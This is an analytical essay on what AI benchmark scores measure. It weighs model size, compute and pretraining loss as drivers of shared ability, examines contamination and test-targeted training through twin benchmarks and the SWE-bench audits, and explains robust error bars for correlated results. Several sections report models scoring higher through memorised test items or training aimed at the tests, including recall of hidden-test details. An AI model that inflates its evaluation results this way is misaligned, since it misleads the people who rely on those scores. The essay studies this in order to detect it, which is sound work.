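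Most open model families have only three to five sizes, so the fit for any single family is weak evidence. A straight line fitted to three random points explains more than 90% of the variance about one time in five. But the pattern held across many families, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages, and chance would not produce that consistency.

The line relating compute to ability differs between model families, so two families with the same compute can have different levels of ability. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently families turn compute into capability. That efficiency reflects both algorithms and data, and their method does not separate the two. If an analyst fits one line to all the families together, a family with good data will score above that line on most benchmarks, so the part of the scores that the line doesn't explain will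 still correlate across benchmarks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted pooled curves of this kind to the scores of 4,395 Open LLM Leaderboard models on 19 BBH reasoning tasks, using the number of parameters instead of compute. Model size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Removing its effect lowered the mean rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is roughly what the formula gives if size explains 31% of the variance in every task. The 19 tasks gave as much evidence as 1.5 unrelated tasks before this adjustment and 2.0 after it.

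Size therefore accounts for only a small part of what these tasks share. Compute might account for more, because models of the same size can be trained with very different amounts of it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training it on 2 trillion, but a regression on size cannot distinguish the two resulting models.

### The structured capabilities model

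Kearns thinks that plain factor models mistake size for ability, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" to separate them. Each AI model has five capabilities, and each capability depends partly on size:

**capability = weight × log(size) + remainder**

Kearns transforms the scores with a logit adjusted for guessing, ln[(s − g)/(100 − s)], where s is the percentage score and g is the percentage that random answers would get right. He then models each transformed score as a weighted sum of the five capabilities plus an error specific to that task.

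In a plain factor model of the untransformed scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for the AI models' size, and draws the same conclusion about the general factor that Ilić and Gignac reported.

Kearns's own results suggest that transforming the scores broke up the dominant factor. A plain factor model of the transformed scores, with no information about size, had factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed almost nothing. The factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still be present in those correlations. Log size explained only 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor, and Kearns cites a figure of 25% for Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

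On the transformed scores, the plain factor model also fits the correlations slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978 for the structured model. The structured model does better on two criteria that weigh a model's likelihood against its number of parameters. This confirms that size helps predict scores, as the simple curves had already shown.

Kearns also compared the methods' predictions. For each task, the methods estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of the task's scores to fit how those scores depend on the capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

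| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both methods that use other benchmark scores predict far better than size alone, so the scores share a lot of information that size doesn't capture. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of its advantage, and Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns also computed the principal components from untransformed scores, so some of the structured model's advantage may come from its transformation of the scores. The comparison did not include a plain factor model, which would have shown whether including size improves predictions.

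Kearns makes no causal claim because the data are observational. The models are open and date from before March 2025, when the leaderboard closed, and the leaderboard did not test agentic skills.

### Models with equal pretraining loss

Companies rarely publish the size or training compute of closed models, but two have recently released pretraining losses, which may be more useful. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability was about 41%. Because loss reflects compute, algorithms and data together, an analyst can use it to hold most of pretraining constant without knowing any of them.

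In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models and proposed limits on development based partly on them. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which adds Anthropic's own benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
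|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 ECI points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

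These figures show that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine a model's general level, and that the whole rise can't have come from more pretraining compute improving text prediction. The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks, since Epoch AI had put o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147 on the public index.

Pretraining may still matter. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, as we would expect if better pretraining helps when later training is similar. Kaplan also picked the models in this comparison to make a point, so they can refute a strict rule but can't measure how closely loss and ability are related in general.

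They also don't prove that reinforcement learning caused the differences, though it is the most likely explanation. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so better scientific training data, for example, might barely change that loss. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. And a single index can't show whether later training raised scores on all the benchmarks or only on those closest to the tasks it rewarded. Finding out would require comparing GPT-4o's and o3's scores on each benchmark.

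GPT-4.5's reception suggests that the two kinds of training might produce different strengths. Its AECI is 4 points above Claude 3.6 Sonnet's, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 the worse of the two at coding. This is weak evidence because it is an outsider's guess about a company's opinion.

### When each developer sped up

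If reinforcement learning raised the scores, they should have risen faster once developers began using it heavily. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster that October. It notes that both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. However, the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated ECI acceleration. If one change in training caused both accelerations, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

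Comparing developers is a better test, because an industry-wide change should appear in every developer's results at the same time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this comparison in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts. OpenAI's ECI slope roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later.

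The rival explanation is that coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist's explanation has the advantage of covering both companies with one cause. But the comparison includes only two companies, each with few models, and similar-looking changes can have different causes. The two explanations also lead to different forecasts, because a one-time boost leaves a steeper but straight line, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep bending the curve upward.

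### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's published losses cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematics problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Most of the recent fall happened quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses. In that fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is small. If it had been 0.03 a year, the ratio would be 5.2.

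Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

Part of that flat stretch could be an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 10% higher, which could hide real progress on the graph. He also notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

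The cause of the sudden fall is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong posts, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch is mostly catching up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. gw presents this as the default explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact.

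Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss began improving faster than its earlier trend while two measures of general capability, the ECI and METR's own index, stayed on trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a model may write thousands before it answers a benchmark question. METR says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

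OpenAI's models improved for years while their loss was nearly flat, and when the loss dropped sharply, the capability indices stayed on trend. This is hard to reconcile with pretraining being the only cause of the general factor. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because whether a curve bends depends on the scale used. The ECI's units come from the fitted formula, and nobody knows how many ECI points a given fall in loss should correspond to.

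### What outsiders can't check

Kearns, like Ruan and colleagues, could run regressions because developers of open models publish model sizes and, often, amounts of training data. Outsiders have to guess these figures for the strongest closed models. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of those released in 2026. If outsiders overestimate compute mainly for the best models, a regression will underestimate how much each increase in compute improved performance. If the errors vary by company, they will also produce correlations among the residuals that wrongly suggest another cause.

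Loss figures don't fill this gap, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, so an analyst can't put Claude and GPT models into one regression on loss. Outsiders would also need to know how much reinforcement learning each model received.

Even access to a company's confidential evidence may not settle the causes. METR examined such evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

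Much of the remaining evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, which differ. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, and said AI had not significantly sped up its progress. In an interview published the next month by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. These people have seen data that nobody else has, but their companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations in public. None of them gives figures that would let an outsider work out how much each cause contributed.

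### One cause, one slowdown

The division matters because the loss of a shared cause can slow every benchmark at once. Suppose twenty curves each rise by 10 points a year, and every input to progress has a 10% chance of running out in a given year. If each curve has its own separate input, about two will stall in a typical year, and the chance that ten or more stall together is below one in 100,000. If instead 7 of the 10 points come from a shared input, there is a 10% chance that all twenty curves lose most of their growth in the same year.

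The average curve is expected to rise by 9 points whether the inputs are separate or shared, but the standard deviation of that average is 0.7 points with separate inputs and 2.1 with a shared one. Twenty curves that have all risen steadily for five years provide little evidence about the risk of the shared input failing if it happened not to fail in those years.

OpenAI's history suggests that one input can sometimes replace another. If its loss figures are right, pretraining barely improved for almost three years, and the benchmark curves kept rising because of gains from later training. But pretraining and reinforcement learning use the same kinds of chips and the same investors' money, so neither could make up for a shortage of chips or money.

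## Testing whether contamination and test-targeted training raise scores together

More compute and better algorithms raise scores by making models more capable. Scores can also rise through contamination, where a model saw the test questions or answers in training, or through test-targeted training, where its developer trained it on tasks like those in the test. Either can affect a single benchmark or dozens at once, but a score table can reveal only the single-benchmark case.

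### What a score table can reveal

In this invented example, five models take four equally hard tests. The last two columns give their average scores on newly written questions of the same kinds and on tasks that no developer has trained for.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | New questions, same kinds | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: baseline | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
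| B: saw test 3 in training | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C: saw all four tests | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| D: trained for all four kinds of task | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| E: better at everything | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model B's leak is easy to spot. B averages 55 on the four tests, so its residual is +15 on test 3 and −5 on each of the others. Models C, D and E have identical scores on the four tests and residuals of zero, so a factor analysis would give all three the same high score on the general factor.

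Kearns suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many benchmarks together can measure an ability well even if each has problems. The argument holds for a leak like B's, which would add only one point to an average over twenty tests, but not for C, whose average is 20 points too high however many leaked tests it includes.

If all five models had seen test 3, the test would look easy, and no model would have a residual. If only the newer models had seen it, the leak would look like progress. Leaks can also spread between columns when benchmarks reuse questions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from the older SWE-bench, so a model that has seen the old set has seen the new one too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, recommends acknowledging the limits of reusing questions.

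### Ways to test for inflated scores

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Even finding no matches would not rule out test-targeted training, because the training tasks teach work in a computer terminal, the skill that one of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, tests.

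Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they need tests that work on the finished model. This table lists four, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Handles leaked questions? | Handles test-targeted training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or newly written twins | Yes, if the questions are really new | Hardly | The twin may be harder or easier |
| Questions newer than the training data | Yes | Hardly | Few questions, and their difficulty varies |
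| Private test sets | Yes, for later models too | Hardly | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Equal fine-tuning before the test | Not reliably | Yes | The tester must be able to train the models |

### Twin benchmarks

Zhang, Da and colleagues built the best-known twin, GSM1k, to match the public benchmark GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). People wrote its 1,205 problems without using language models, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. A lower score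 on GSM1k is therefore unlikely to mean that its problems are harder.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or none. The developers of those leading models may still have trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. A twin therefore measures how much a leak inflates a score, which can be zero even if the model has seen the questions.

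Leaked test questions didn't explain all of the gaps either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation.) One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers also collect training data similar to the benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it.

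Even with 1,205 questions, the gap for a single model is imprecise. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on both sets would show a gap of more than 3 points in either direction about one time in twenty. The repeated gaps within the Phi and Mistral families are better evidence than any single model's result.

Testing whether two benchmarks share inflation requires a twin of each. Suppose that each model's gap between original and twin has a standard deviation of 4 points on both benchmarks, and that the two gaps correlate at 0.5 across models. Their covariance is 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 8, which estimates the variance of the shared inflation. Luck on particular questions doesn't contribute, because it is independent between the two benchmarks. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, shared inflation accounts for only 8/225, or 3.6%, of their variance. Even this small share can remove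 most of the benefit of adding benchmarks. If another 30% of the variance is specific to each benchmark, as in the first section's example, the errors correlate at 0.036/0.336, or 0.11, and twenty benchmarks are worth about 6.6 independent ones.

Rewriting existing questions is easier than writing new ones, but it can change their meaning. In an experiment published in 2025, adding one supposedly irrelevant sentence to each arithmetic problem reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. A 2026 rerun with newly generated sentences produced almost the same fall. But when a model from another company checked those sentences, it classified only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most about 2 points, which was within chance. Most of the original fall may therefore have come from ambiguous questions rather than memorised ones.

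### New questions and private ones

Questions written after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data. Early language models were much less likely to beat the trivial baseline of always giving the most common answer on datasets released after their training data was collected than on older ones. This suggests that contamination raised scores on the older datasets, but the newer datasets may also have been harder.

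Comparing models with different cutoff dates helps separate the effect of harder problems from the effect of leaked ones. Suppose model X, trained on data up to June, solves 80% of a contest's spring problems and 60% of its autumn problems. Model Y, trained on data up to December, solves 82% and 78%. Y's training data could include both sets, so its 4-point fall is a rough measure of how much harder the autumn problems were. The other 16 points of X's fall suggest that its training data included some of the spring problems. But with only 30 problems in each set, luck moves each score by about 7 points, so a real comparison would need several contests.

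Dated questions stop being useful once a newer model has trained on them. Private sets last longer, but testing a closed model on them exposes the questions to its developer. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems out of GSM1k in case the rest leaked this way. Keeping questions private also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, which can be as serious a problem as leaks.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

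SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from bugs in 12 public Python projects, whose fixes are also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for leaks in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could know only from training. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its ID number. The test shows that all three companies' models were exposed to some tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

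Faulty tasks give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) seriously flawed, mostly because the tests reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

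GPT-5.2 earned 6 points of its score by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's history. It may have solved some of the other 30 by lucky guesses, so memory contributed at most 6 points through these tasks. That maximum is still far more than the one point by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark.

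OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified because the same search found fewer and milder leaks in Pro. But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes Pro as more difficult, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. A lower score on Pro than on Verified therefore doesn't measure contamination on Verified.

Top scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check counted 27.4% of tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 34.1%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark by the first count and 9.4% by the second. The other broken tasks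 have misleading instructions or unreasonable tests. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 77% by the first count or 75% by the second. The top score of 80.3% is higher, so models do pass some of them. They may remember the fixes or guess well from the surrounding code, but the audit didn't test which.

The two benchmarks also share a source of error. Both use tests that programmers wrote to check one particular code change, and such tests often reject other correct solutions. Agreement between Verified and Pro is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two coding benchmarks with different origins.

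Few benchmarks have had audits this thorough. Epoch AI has begun a wider effort, Benchmark Reviews, which rates benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These reviews would help most in judging independence if they recorded where each benchmark's questions and grading came from.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Both better algorithms and test-targeted training can make newer models beat older ones at equal compute. The previous section treated this result as a sign of better algorithms. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) separated the two causes in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it.

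They studied 56 open base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy with the formula

**accuracy = chance level + a × max(0, log compute − c) + lead × newer**

where "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. Below the compute level c, models only guess. The "lead" is how many points better newer models do at equal compute. For the fine-tuning, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and, separately, about 600,000 mathematics problems.

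The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the difference was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 9 and 22 points, similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning both the tuned and untuned versions afterward removed that difference too.

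A second experiment separated the effects of practice from those of memory. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both benchmarks as multiple-choice tests and converted MMLU to the cloze format.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice |
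|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

If the newer models had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats. Their advantage appeared only in multiple choice, which suggests that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions, not that they knew more. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag. Practice with one answer format can therefore raise scores on three benchmarks with different content, and this shared rise can look like a general factor in a score table.

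Models' scores still differed after equal fine-tuning, and the fitted formula explained 99% of the variance on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, up from 94% and 90%. But the method doesn't account for newer models being cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training compute but has almost nine times as many parameters.

Fine-tuning can also reveal ability that an ordinary test misses. On MMLU, the compute at which the older models began to beat guessing fell from about 1.3 × 10²² operations to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after they were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples. A model that scores at chance may therefore need only a little fine-tuning to do better.

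The results may not carry over to current frontier models, because all of this work predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did find similar effects on five harder benchmarks and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Repeating the tests on current models would be difficult because outsiders can't freely fine-tune most closed models, and equal preparation for a long software task would require data that costs far more than a set of multiple-choice questions.

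### When benchmarks and models shape each other

Developers train models for benchmarks, and designers also build benchmarks around models. A test on which every frontier model scores 0% or 100% can't rank them, so designers look for tasks that current models can almost do, and developers then work on those tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to build meaningful new benchmarks. The influence of benchmarks on development has helped the field as well as distorted it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt, one of the researchers behind the fine-tuning experiments, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The article traces the deep learning boom to a 2012 result on an image benchmark.

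According to an argument published in August 2026, this feedback can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, as developers were building models that were especially good at those things. A general index measures a mixture of the abilities its benchmarks test, so changing the mixture can change the slope. Suppose reasoning always improves by 20 points a year and everything else by 10. An index that is 20% reasoning rises by 12 points a year, and one that is 80% reasoning rises by 18. If new benchmarks shift the index from the first mixture to the second, it rises 50% faster even though no ability is improving faster than before.

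The data behind the ECI give the argument some support. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes that are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration. METR's time horizon also combines two sets of tasks that may differ in steepness, so the fact that it and the ECI both show an acceleration in 2024 could be partly an artefact.

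This evidence is thin, as the argument's author accepts. Steeper slopes alone don't distort the ECI, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope. They matter if the assumed logistic curve is wrong or if the new benchmarks measure something different. A change in the mixture of subjects would also have to be extreme to explain all of Epoch AI's estimated 90% acceleration. Even if the index had switched from measuring no reasoning to measuring only reasoning, reasoning would have to have been improving 1.9 times as fast as everything else. Refitting the index with the same mixture of subjects before and after the break would test this directly, though many of the older benchmarks are now too easy to help.

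### When targeted training builds real ability

Defenders of test-targeted training usually argue that practice teaches real skills. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Even models with inflated scores can have real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

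The defence succeeds for someone who needs exactly the four kinds of work in the invented table, since models D and E are equally useful to them. But it fails if someone takes four rising scores as evidence of general improvement, because D's gains don't extend beyond that work.

Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that nobody trained for, distinguishes D from E. One measure of it is the gain on those tasks divided by the gain on the trained ones, which is 0 for D and 1 for E. In the format experiment, the newer base models had an advantage of about 12 points on multiple-choice ARC but almost none on the same questions in cloze format. Transfer from that kind of training was therefore close to zero, even when only the format changed.

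To measure transfer in current models, a tester could write two matched sets of unusual tasks, test existing models on both, then publish one set and keep the other private. If later models improve faster on the published set, they were probably trained on its questions. If scores on both sets jump only after publication, developers have probably begun training for that kind of task. Steady improvement on both sets before publication would be good evidence of transfer, as long as no developer was already training on similar tasks.

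Nobody seems to have run this test on frontier models, and the evidence is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1% on the Remote Labor Index suggests little of its ability carried over to paid freelance work. The best score has since risen a lot, but developers now report results on that index and may be training for similar projects. Stewart reports that models have become much better at spotting mistakes in furniture assembly. This looks more like transfer because few developers are likely to have trained for it, though outsiders can't confirm that. Models have also begun solving open mathematics problems, which had no published answers to memorise. Those solutions are strong evidence of real mathematical ability, but they provide little evidence of transfer to other kinds of work because developers train heavily on mathematics.

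## Computing error bars when results are correlated

Suppose an analyst has measured how fast scores rose on twelve benchmarks last year and wants the average gain, with an error bar. The effective-number formula needs the correlation between the errors, which the analyst doesn't know. Robust variance estimation doesn't need it. The analyst specifies only which results might be related, and the method estimates the combined effect of their correlations from the results. It can also put an error bar on how much a predictor, such as whether a computer can grade the benchmark, affects the gain.

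The method comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. One study often reports several related outcomes but not how strongly they correlate. Hedges, Tipton and Johnson (2010) developed the estimator for this situation in *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates*. With benchmarks, a cluster takes the place of a study.

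### Twelve gains in four clusters

In this invented example, each of four subjects has three benchmarks. The overall mean gain is 11.25 percentage points per year. A residual is a benchmark's gain minus that mean.

| Subject | Gains | Mean | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14, 15, 16 | 15 | +11.25 |
| Law | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | −3.75 |
| Mathematics | 12, 13, 14 | 13 | +5.25 |
| Medicine | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | −12.75 |

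The ordinary standard error is the standard deviation of the twelve gains, 3.28, divided by √12, which gives 0.95. The 95% interval is 9.2 to 13.3. This calculation treats the gains as twelve independent measurements, but gains in the same subject differ by at most 2 points, while the subject means differ by up to 8.

For a simple average of N results in m clusters, the robust estimate of the variance is

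**variance = [m / (m − 1)] × (1/N²) × Σ (sum of the cluster's residuals)²**

The four squared sums are 126.6, 14.1, 27.6 and 162.6, which add up to 330.75. Dividing by 12² gives 2.30, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 3.06. The standard error is the square root of 3.06, which is 1.75.

The formula adds up the residuals in each cluster before squaring, so the result includes the product of every two residuals as well as the square of each one. If errors in a cluster tend to have the same sign, most of those products are positive and the variance rises. The products roughly cancel over many clusters if the errors are unrelated. The residuals are slightly too small because the mean was computed from the same clusters, and the factor m/(m − 1) corrects for this.

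With four clusters, the interval uses the t distribution with m − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, so it extends 3.18 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It runs from 5.7 to 16.8 and is 2.7 times as wide as the ordinary interval.

Because the clusters are the same size, the ordinary formula also gives 1.75 when applied to the four subject means, 15, 10, 13 and 7. The estimated correlation between two gains in the same subject is 0.92. The average correlation over all 66 pairs of benchmarks, most of which are in different subjects, is 0.17. With that average, the effective-number formula gives the twelve benchmarks the weight of 4.2 independent ones.

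### Estimating the effect of a predictor

The general version is a weighted regression. Each cluster j has a list of results Tⱼ, a table of predictors Xⱼ and a table of weights Wⱼ. The estimated coefficients are

**b = (Σ Xⱼ′WⱼXⱼ)⁻¹ Σ Xⱼ′WⱼTⱼ**

and their estimated variances and covariances are

**V = [m / (m − p)] (Σ Xⱼ′WⱼXⱼ)⁻¹ (Σ Xⱼ′Wⱼeⱼeⱼ′WⱼXⱼ) (Σ Xⱼ′WⱼXⱼ)⁻¹**

Here eⱼ is the list of residuals in cluster j, p is the number of coefficients, and the prime mark means rows and columns are swapped. The middle bracket replaces the squared sums in the simpler formula, and the outer brackets convert the result to the scale of the coefficients.

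In *robumeta*, a guide to software for the method, Fisher and Tipton (2015) note that the products eⱼeⱼ′ are poor estimates of the covariances in any one cluster. The method works because errors in these estimates average out over many clusters. Its accuracy depends on the number of clusters, so adding benchmarks to the same four subjects does little to improve it.

In the example, gains average 14 points on the coding and mathematics benchmarks, which a computer can grade, and 8.5 points on the law and medicine benchmarks. Whether a computer can grade a benchmark depends only on its subject, so the regression compares two subjects with two others and has only 2 degrees of freedom. The robust interval for the 5.5-point difference runs from −2.3 to 13.3, which includes zero. An ordinary regression gives an interval from 3.4 to 7.6, which makes the evidence that computer-graded benchmarks rise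 faster look firmer than it is.

### Choosing the clusters

An analyst could group benchmark results by subject, developer, model family, harness or source of questions. Each cluster should contain results whose errors might move together, but the choice also depends on the question. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the choice of clusters depends on how the researcher sampled the data and who received the treatment, not just on correlation within groups. For instance, if the predictor is how much reinforcement learning a developer uses, the clusters should be developers, because the developer determines the predictor's value.

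To see how much the choice matters, suppose the three gains in each subject belong to developers X, Y and Z, in that order. The developers' average gains are then 10.25, 11.25 and 12.25.

| Clusters | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 11 | 9.2 to 13.3 |
| 3 developers | 0.58 | 2 | 8.8 to 13.7 |
| 4 subjects | 1.75 | 3 | 5.7 to 16.8 |
| Both | 1.58 | 2 | 4.4 to 18.1 |

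Clustering by developer gives the smallest standard error because every developer has one result in each subject, so the high coding gain and the low medical gain largely cancel when the formula adds up a developer's residuals. Clustering this way is appropriate if only these four subjects matter and the uncertainty is about how other developers would do, but it is a mistake if the subjects represent a wider range of work, because all three developers' averages depend on the same choice of subjects.

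Two-way clustering allows for both kinds of dependence. *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2011) gives an estimator for groupings that cross, as subjects and developers do here. The analyst adds the variance clustered by subject to the variance clustered by developer, then subtracts the variance clustered by subject and developer together, because the sum double-counts pairs of results that share both. In the example, the variance is 3.06 + 0.33 − 0.90 = 2.50, and the standard error is 1.58.

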